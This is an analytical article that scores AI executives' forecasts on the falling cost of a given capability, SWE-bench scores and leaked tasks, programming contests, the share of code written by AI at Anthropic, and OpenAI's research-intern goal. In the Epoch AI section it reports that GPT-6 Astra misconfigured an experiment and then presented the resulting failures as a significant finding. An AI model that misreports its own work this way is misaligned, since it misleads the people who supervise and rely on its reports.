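Epoch AI's newsletter gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine but the cost only by about three, so each token must have cost almost three times as much. Anyone watching only token prices would have thought this ability was getting more expensive. The threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

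Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured costs this way on a larger scale. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. The benchmarks tested science, mathematics and software engineering, and the data ran from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, it fell little more than half as fast. The software engineering estimate is the least certain because it covers only 19 models.

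How fast prices fell also depended heavily on how hard the task was. The cost of scores in the top band of the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band. This agrees with the pattern in Epoch AI's data. A plausible explanation is that the first model to reach a new level tends to be large and expensive, and other developers can then train smaller models to imitate its answers. The price of an ability that has been cheap for years has less room to fall.

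Better methods account for much of the decline. To isolate their effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves sellers little profit margin to cut, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left an improvement of about threefold a year. If they are right, the rest of the five- to tenfold fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting thinner margins, which can't shrink forever.

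The newest estimate, from a September 2026 Epoch AI article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye, is a little higher, with prices falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the method behind a matching estimate that Roodman had made with Luke Emberson. Roodman and Emberson searched across models, reasoning settings and token limits for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, and found that its cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Their method addresses the main criticism of Epoch AI's earlier work because it counts the tokens that reasoning models use.

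### Why other indexes fall more slowly

Zhu estimates that the price of a model of given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That is a factor of 1.7, far less than tenfold. The uncertainty is large, from 10% to 59% a year, but even a 59% fall is a factor of only 2.4. Zhu applied an approach that economists have long used to separate falls in computer prices from improvements in the computers themselves. Zhu's index tracks monthly price changes by combining about 21,000 posted prices with a single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks.

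One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index averages over every model on sale, including overpriced ones that a careful buyer would avoid, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest. This can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the mid-level capability of January 2025, and it fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. For models that would have been in the top quarter at that date, the lowest price fell by a factor of 2.3 a year.

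Another reason is that Zhu's main index measures the price of tokens, so it misses any saving from models that use fewer of them, as in the FrontierMath example. Zhu also tried to build a per-task index but couldn't establish a decline. The available token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore says the per-task index can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

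*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) falls in between. Its index, which also adjusts for quality, declines by about 70% a year, a factor of 3.3, from February 2024 to October 2026.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier and found that prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones, which means they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These figures understate how quickly any fixed ability got cheaper, because a budget model in 2026 could do far more than one in 2023.

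Altman's tenfold saving was available only to customers willing to change models. Zhu found that the price of the same model from the same seller fell by only about 7% a year. Half of the quality-adjusted decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that the prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models had launched at promotional prices that their makers later raised.

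### Whether tenfold was right

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Annual factor | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Token price at a fixed MMLU score | 2021 to 2024 | 10 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Token price at fixed scores, median | 2021 to February 2025 | 50 | 7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months |
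| Epoch AI, FrontierMath example | Cost of solving about 27% of the problems | April to December 2025 | 5 | 17 months |
| Epoch AI, newest estimate | Cheapest way to reach a level of performance | 2023 to 2026 | 13 | 11 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Token price adjusted for quality | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3 | 23 months |
| Zhu | Token price adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 | 54 months |

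Altman's phrase "the cost to use a given level of AI" fits estimates of cost per task better than estimates of cost per token. Measured per task, his forecast of a tenfold fall a year was about right for difficult mathematics, science and software tests, where estimates range from 5-fold to 13-fold. Costs fell faster than he forecast for abilities that only the newest models had, at 31-fold a year on the science test, and much more slowly for easy tasks that AI could already do cheaply.

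Most of this evidence, however, comes partly or wholly from before the forecast. The last price in Epoch AI's first estimate dates from the month Altman published his essay, so the factor of 50 tests only his description of the past. Only the FrontierMath example, with a factor of about 5, falls entirely in the later period. Zhu's index, with a factor of 1.7, falls almost entirely in that period and shows no drop in price in the first seven months of 2026. One example and a disputed index are not enough to show that the decline has slowed, but they make it hard to argue that Altman was too cautious. His forecast of a tenfold drop each year was roughly on time, and if it was wrong about the period since February 2025, the decline it predicted was probably too fast.

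### Rising bills for the best models

Many customers' AI bills have gone up even though the price of a given level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a fixed score on their benchmarks fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available models on them rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, a task that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later at the same quality, but $300 to $1,800 with the best model then available.

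New models cost more to run because they are bigger and do more reasoning before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending. Agents raise costs further because they search, use tools and check their own work, which can turn a single task into dozens of requests. O'Reilly reported in August 2026 that the research firm Gartner expected organisations to spend about $23 billion that year on cloud infrastructure for running models and $19 billion on training them. It would be the first year in which running models cost more than training them.

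The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this cost will last. He argues that reinforcement learning, the method behind much recent progress, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every task.

Epoch AI replies that the burden is real but temporary for any particular task. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000, and the price falls tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The writer isn't sure the trend will continue, because very small models may never be able to do an agent's work however well they are trained, and models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Both sides could be right, since each task gets cheaper once AI can do it and customers keep moving on to harder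 ones.

Altman's forecast was about the cost of a fixed ability, so rising bills don't refute it. He also gave reasons to expect them in his essay, writing that lower prices "lead to much more use" and that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. If so, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost.

He was less careful in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI looked "about to deliver on ‘intelligence too cheap to meter.’" The phrase comes from an old promise about nuclear electricity. It gives no price or level of intelligence, so nobody can score it as they can the tenfold claim. If it meant that AI bills would soon stop mattering, it had not come true by 2026.

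## Coding scores, programming contests and the share of code written by AI

In late 2024 and early 2025, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, made three forecasts about programming, each looking about a year ahead or less. Amodei expected AI to score around 90% on a standard benchmark, and later expected it to be writing 90% of code. Altman thought an OpenAI model might become the world's best competitive programmer. AI reached the benchmark score a few months late. It won one leading contest within Altman's year but came second in another. The forecast about writing code is the hardest to judge, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Even at Anthropic, it probably came true about a year late if only finished code counts.

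### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench measures whether AI can fix problems in real software. Its makers collected problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers had since fixed. A model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. It gets credit only if the edited code passes every test in two sets, which the model can't see. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

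OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that many of the original tasks were unfair. Some reports were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. That removed 68% of the tasks. The company chose 500 of the rest and called the new set SWE-bench Verified.

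The tasks are mostly small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score therefore shows that AI can make modest repairs to code it has never worked on, which is much less demanding than running a software project.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In an interview released on 11 November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic's latest model scored about 50% on SWE-bench, up from a best score of 3 or 4% at the start of the year. He added, "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He then said that he didn't know, and that it "might even be less than that", probably meaning less than a year, though he could have meant less than 90%. Either way, the word "probably" makes 90% a central estimate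 for November 2025.

By his figures, the best score had risen about 47 points in ten months. At that pace AI would have reached 100% before the following November, so his forecast allowed for some slowing. But part of the rise came from a change of test. SWE-bench Verified didn't exist until August 2024, so the 3 or 4% must refer to the original SWE-bench, while 50% matches the new model's result on the Verified set. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original set and 33% on the Verified one.

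The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, nine points short of the forecast 90%. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* attributes it to Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5. That was still the record on 23 February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the record had risen by only six points in six months. By June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the benchmark as saturated, which it defined as a score close to 100%, or as close as faulty questions allow. AI therefore probably passed 90% between late February and June 2026, which gives an error of +3 to +7 months on a lead time of twelve months. Outside forecasters surveyed around the time of the forecast also overestimated the 2025 score.

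### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark by then, because it no longer trusted them. Its staff had picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

One of these asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it would take account of Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests called a new function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description didn't mention that name. A model could therefore write a correct solution and still fail because it had called the function something else.

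The faulty problems made 90% harder to reach. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 with faulty tests or descriptions would score (500 − 82) / 500, or 83.6%. To reach 90%, it would also need to pass at least 32 of the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 404 problems. If all of those were sound, it solved 97% of the sound problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and if Opus 4.5 solved the same number by luck or memory, it solved 89% of the sound problems. This calculation is rough because OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for o3. But it suggests that by the end of 2025 the best model could do around nine tenths of the tasks with fair tests, much as Amodei had forecast.

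The audit also found that the scores are too high because the 12 projects are public, so their code and the original fixes end up in the text that companies use to train models. OpenAI prompted three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce details of the benchmark's tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved one nearly impossible task, in which the tests required a particular parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. Its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

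Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended. Clauday concludes from this that "half the apparent skill was leakage", which goes too far because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder by design, so a lower score would be expected even without leakage. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses 484 of its problems.

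Amodei's forecast, as he worded it, was a little too optimistic. The audit partly excuses the nine-point shortfall, but it also makes the later scores above 90% less impressive, because some of the last points came from problems that a programmer with no knowledge of the answers would probably fail. Nobody disputes the scores themselves, though, because outsiders can apply the benchmark's fixed scoring rule.

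### Altman and the programming rankings

Competitive programmers write programs to solve short puzzles within a time limit. A computer checks each program by running it on hidden test cases. Contest sites such as Codeforces rank regular entrants by a rating much like the Elo ratings for Go programs.

At the University of Tokyo in February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked about a millionth in the world at competitive programming. A later model reached the top 10,000, and o3, announced in December 2024, ranked 175th. He said an internal model now ranked around 50th and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said much the same soon afterwards.

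Altman hedged this remark with "maybe", and it was partly a self-set goal, since OpenAI could decide how much effort to spend on contests. Moving from 175th to 50th is less progress towards first place than it sounds, because ratings are close together lower down the list and spread out near the top. The last few places can therefore take more improvement than the previous hundred.

OpenAI's first big test that year was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July. In the heuristic division, finalists spend ten hours on a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer, and better solutions earn more points. OpenAI's model came second. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at the company, beat it by about 9.5%.

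In September, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both attempted the problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals. Student teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system, competing in a separate track for AI under the same time limit, solved all 12. It got 11 right on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. The best student team solved 11, and Google's system solved 10.

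If "number one" means finishing above everyone else in a leading contest, AI therefore met the forecast with more than three months to spare. I count this as met rather than beaten because Altman had named the end of the year as a deadline. If it means being better than every human programmer, the ICPC result isn't enough to judge the forecast, since the entrants are students and many of the world's best competitors are too old to enter. The AtCoder final was a stronger test, and a human finalist won it.

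The two events also reward different skills. An ICPC problem has a correct answer, usually built from known techniques, and a program either passes every test or fails. A ten-hour optimisation problem rewards finding better and better approaches and knowing which ones to drop. AI was already catching up on this second kind of problem by December, when an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, running on OpenAI and Google models, won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against about 800 people. A regular contest is shorter than the finals and has a less select field, and the winning agent wasn't OpenAI's, but the result suggests that Altman's hedged date was close to right even for this kind of problem.

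Altman was most likely thinking of a Codeforces rating, because OpenAI had used one to present o3. On that reading, the forecast looks slightly too early. In February 2026 Google reported a rating of 3,455 for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, which only a handful of people had exceeded but which wasn't first place. Topping the ratings is harder than winning a single contest because a rating averages over many contests.

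### What Amodei forecast in March 2025

Amodei made his forecast about the share of code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He was talking about jobs, and said coding was where AI was making the most progress. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He was more careful about the twelve-month forecast, saying "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, including the overall design.

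The forecast's range has its midpoint in late July 2025 and ends in September, while the hedged remark points to March 2026. Amodei did not specify in either whether "the code" meant all the code in the world or code at companies like Anthropic, or whether to count lines, finished features or hours of work.

The forecast was bold even for Anthropic. Amodei made it a few weeks after the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Until that release, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its codebase.

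### "Absolutely true" within Anthropic

In September 2025, when the six months ran out, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied, "on many teams", and said it wasn't uniform. Most news articles that reported his first answer left out this qualification.

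Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim for Redwood Research, using these public statements and private conversations, including some with Anthropic employees. He interpreted the forecast as applying only to Anthropic and counted merged code, which is code that engineers have added to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that might reach customers. He believed AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. When he counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

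Greenblatt therefore judged the forecast to be false in its ordinary sense, though not absurdly so. He interpreted Amodei as being about 65% confident that it would come true within six months, and estimated that it would take 9 to 15 months. He thought he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei, on the scale that Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their olympiad bet. One bit corresponds to a doubling of probability, so Greenblatt would have given failure a slightly more than 70% chance, compared with Amodei's implied 35%. One such result is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

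He considered the reading charitable to Amodei, and he was probably right. Companies that do routine work might be able to have AI write even more of their code, but Anthropic has the easiest access to Claude and the most reason to use it.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain exactly what it counted. The company did so in June 2026, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. It explained that its leaders' higher figures of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, much the same distinction Greenblatt had drawn eight months earlier. Anthropic called the 80% figure conservative because its system fails to recognise some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, not people.

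In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it far better evidence than a remark on stage. However, it is less precise than the June report. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or state how much of Claude's code was used without human changes.

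If the September figure measures roughly the same thing as the May one, Anthropic passed 90% between June and September 2026, 10 to 14 months after the midpoint of Amodei's range and 9 to 12 months after its end. Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months from the forecast ended in June 2026, so he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

The twelve-month remark was also wrong if scored as a rough central estimate. In May 2026, two months after the forecast date, Claude's share of merged code was only a little over 80%. The "over 90%" in September doesn't clearly amount to "essentially all" either.

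### Why the share of lines can mislead

AI can write 90% of a company's code without replacing any of the code that people used to write. Suppose engineers go on typing exactly as much as before, and AI adds enough to make the total *k* times as large. Then:

AI's share = 1 − 1/k

If engineers type as much code as before and AI writes the rest, AI's share reaches 90% when total output is ten times what it was. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the same assumption, that rise would put AI's share at 87.5%, which is consistent with the official figure of more than 80%. In the third quarter, the average volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). That would give a share of 98%.

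Anthropic's engineers almost certainly write less code by hand than they used to. One employee told the company in the spring of 2026 that they hadn't written any code in about five months, and the prospectus describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work. But the share of code written by AI can't show this by itself, because it also rises when AI produces code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

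John Gruber made the second point on Daring Fireball in March 2026. He suspected that people were still writing about as many lines of code as a year earlier, while AI might be adding ten times as many for apps and services that otherwise wouldn't exist. He thought the ratio might reach 100, 1,000 or more within a few years. On this view, the human share of code could shrink to almost nothing while programmers stayed as busy as before.

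### Everyone else's code

Many listeners took Amodei to mean all software, and by that standard his forecast clearly had not come true by its deadline. Shortly after the six months ended, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and its answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. These figures are a chatbot's summary of surveys rather than a measurement, but even a large error would leave the share well short of 90%.

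Figures from other large companies were also much lower. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, an article marking the forecast's first anniversary, cites about 25% at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. Google's figure predates the forecast and Microsoft's predates its deadline, so they show how far the industry had to go but not when, or whether, it reached the predicted level.

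The best clue for 2026 comes from GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's software and where programmers record each batch of changes as a "commit". According to Anthropic's June report, GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making a billion commits a year and AI agents made the rest, AI's share of commits would be 93%. This is only a rough guide to AI's share of code, because some of the growth must come from people, a commit can contain one line or thousands, and many companies keep their code elsewhere. Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with any activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, but that doesn't measure how much of each project the agents wrote.

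Gruber thought AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code worldwide by 13 March 2026. He could be right, since agents can produce enormous amounts of code. But most of that code would be new material of uncertain value, and AI's share of the code in software that banks, hospitals and airlines depend on could be far lower.

### Code written and work done

Amodei called AI writing 90% of code a "weak criterion" in his 2026 interview with Patel, according to the summary in *SWE replaced by AI in 2-3 years* (2026). The last stage he described was AI doing every task that software engineers do today, including setting technical direction. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI would reach that stage within one to three years, so the forecast isn't due until 2027 at the earliest.

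Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so automating it saves less time than the share of code written by AI suggests. If an engineer spends 40% of the working week writing code and AI removes 90% of that time, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, which makes the engineer about 1.6 times as productive. The other tasks limit the gain, however fast AI writes code. Anthropic's engineers, for example, already can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

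In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. One reader of his post would have been surprised by anything below four times as productive, because engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic also said that the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

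Some of the extra output is clearly valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have assigned an engineer to that for four years, so Claude didn't take this work over from anyone.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. That month, ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported that Claude was carrying out 26% of the tasks involved in developing the company's new models, a broader measure of how much work AI was doing.

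The table measures each error from late July 2025, the midpoint of Amodei's range.

| Meaning of "90 percent of the code" | Evidence | When AI reached it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025, by Greenblatt's estimate | Probably late 2025 or early 2026 | About +3 to +8 months |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Probably June to September 2026 | +10 to +14 months |
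| All new code in the world | About 40% in autumn 2025, by Claude's estimate | Unclear, perhaps during 2026 | Probably +6 months or more |
| Work done by software engineers | AI still needs people to set goals and review code | Not yet | Still growing |

### The best reply on each side

In early 2025, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's code, and sceptics such as Gruber found Amodei's forecast of 90% ridiculous. Within 19 months of Claude Code's release, the figure at Anthropic was over 90%, so his defenders can say he was right about what most people doubted. Someone who planned for the forecast in March 2025 would have been about a year early, but dismissing it would have left them badly unprepared. Amodei had also said from the beginning that programmers would still have to make the design decisions, so critics who pointed to their continued employment were rebutting a forecast he hadn't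 made.

His critics can reply that a year is a large error for a forecast of three to six months. AI took 15 to 18 months from the day he spoke to reach 90% of merged code at Anthropic, at least two and a half times the upper end of his range. He was speaking to a general audience about the future of jobs, and a listener would have taken "the code" to mean everyone's code. The narrower meanings appeared only after the forecast date had arrived. He then called the forecast "absolutely true" when, by Greenblatt's estimate, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code.

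Amodei has the better case on direction, but the critics have the better case on timing, because he expected the change too soon under every plausible reading of his forecast. He also correctly predicted a steep climb in SWE-bench scores but expected it too soon. His forecast was noticeably more accurate for SWE-bench, which has a fixed scoring rule, than for the share of code written by AI, which he didn't say how to measure. Greenblatt would like company leaders to make more forecasts with clearly defined measures, for 3 to 12 months ahead, about things that matter more than lines of code. His suggestions include which software tasks AI will be able to complete on its own and how much it will speed up a company's engineers.

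## Forecasts that AI would take over AI research

AI companies have also forecast when AI will do their own work. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had built the intern, a fair claim if the intern is allowed plenty of help. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI", a much more ambitious milestone, for late 2026 or early 2027. It had not arrived by early December 2026, although AI had made the company's research considerably faster.

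### OpenAI's wording before and after

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented both goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Altman said the company was internally on course to meet them (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). He called them the "core thrust of our research program" (Engadget), but also warned on X that "we may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

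Neither man said what test an AI system would have to pass to count as an intern. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki's roadmap described a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using enormous amounts of computation. The length of its tasks became public the following March, when Heaven (2026) wrote about an "autonomous AI research intern" in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In September OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction".

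| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | AI researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly speeds up researchers' work | Fully automated; completes large research projects independently |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous"; handles tasks that take a person a few days | A system of many agents |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

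The intern target changed little. The length of "a few days" had been public for six months, so OpenAI didn't choose it late to fit its results. "Under human direction" is weaker than "autonomous", but it is a natural reading of the original word "intern", since interns need supervision. The biggest change is that the definition no longer mentions speeding up research. OpenAI addressed that elsewhere in its announcement, but only as an impression that many of its staff shared.

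A more serious problem is that none of the versions specifies how often the intern must succeed, so the target was loose enough from the start that OpenAI had little need to change it. A system that finishes one three-day task in ten and one that finishes nine in ten both "can" carry out such tasks.

The 2028 target has moved further. In October 2025 OpenAI planned for the AI researcher to work independently, but it now describes the researcher as working under human supervision. The change may be for safety reasons, since Pachocki wrote in September that the challenge was to automate research while keeping people involved. Even so, anyone scoring the goal in 2028 should use the original wording. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting to "define what that means" for the AI researcher, and OpenAI still has time to publish a test.

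### Hours of use and rates of success

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how heavily its researchers use AI, not how well the AI performs. The company calculated its figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by adding up the hours that agents spent running, dividing by eight and comparing the result with human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that the number may sound like extra researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output". But an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea still adds a full workday to the total.

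Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Researchers presumably got something from running so many agents, but staff at a company that makes the agents also have unusually cheap access and are strongly encouraged to try them.

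OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though the company had much more computing power by then. More persuasive evidence comes from the office hours that several teams used to hold for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them, most likely because agents had become good enough at solving these problems.

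To measure ability directly, OpenAI had an AI classifier review the tasks researchers had given agents, judge whether the agents had succeeded, and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

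| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved quickly. In October they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Results varied widely by type of work, with an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

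The intern's definition includes tasks of a few days, which are longer than anything in the table. In October, doubling the task length from roughly three hours to roughly six multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. If each further doubling did the same, the odds for a 24-hour task, or three working days, would be 0.54 × 0.63² ≈ 0.21, a success rate of about 18%. This extrapolates from only two points, but it suggests that agents rarely finished such tasks alone. OpenAI's claim therefore relies on the human direction that its definition allows.

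The true rates could be higher or lower. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the figures leave out work that nobody would trust agents to do. But they probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Tests by Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI and METR, which don't sell AI models, have run tests that provide an outside check. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded the models' work by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

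*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65% on its tasks. One was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing just before it announced its intern. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have earned their points on the easier parts. A manager would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for changes.

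An error by GPT-6 Astra shows why an AI intern needs a supervisor. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the finished report might have believed it.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

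METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave models some of the less clearly defined work in AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

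These results do not refute OpenAI's claim, because Epoch AI applied a stricter standard. It required models to produce work that met a permanent employee's standard without correction, which few interns could do. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and OpenAI's claim covered only clearly defined tasks. But the results do count against interpreting "research intern" to mean that a laboratory can leave AI to do research.

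### Scoring a goal that a company sets itself

OpenAI deserves credit for publicly naming a target and a date nearly a year ahead, admitting that it might fail, and reporting back in the month it had named. Few forecasts by AI executives are as easy to follow up. The main objection to counting this forecast as a success is that OpenAI defined the target, took the measurements and decided that it had passed, as Gear Live complained. The company had also organised its research around the goal, so the forecast was partly a plan.

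The intern goal still counts as met on time, with a forecast error of zero, because OpenAI's system fits a reasonable reading of the goal's original wording. It does not count as a beaten forecast, because September 2026 was a deadline. If "intern" had meant a system that usually completes multi-day tasks on its own, OpenAI would have missed the date, and the error would still be growing.

One way to judge how much foresight the goal took is to compare it with what people outside the company expected at the time. Ryan Greenblatt, who was sceptical of Anthropic's much bolder forecast, wrote for Redwood Research in late 2025 that he expected AI systems by early 2027 to succeed more often than not, without help, at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. If the odds of success at OpenAI keep growing as they did from March to October, its agents will pass 50% on tasks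 of four to eight hours in about February 2027.

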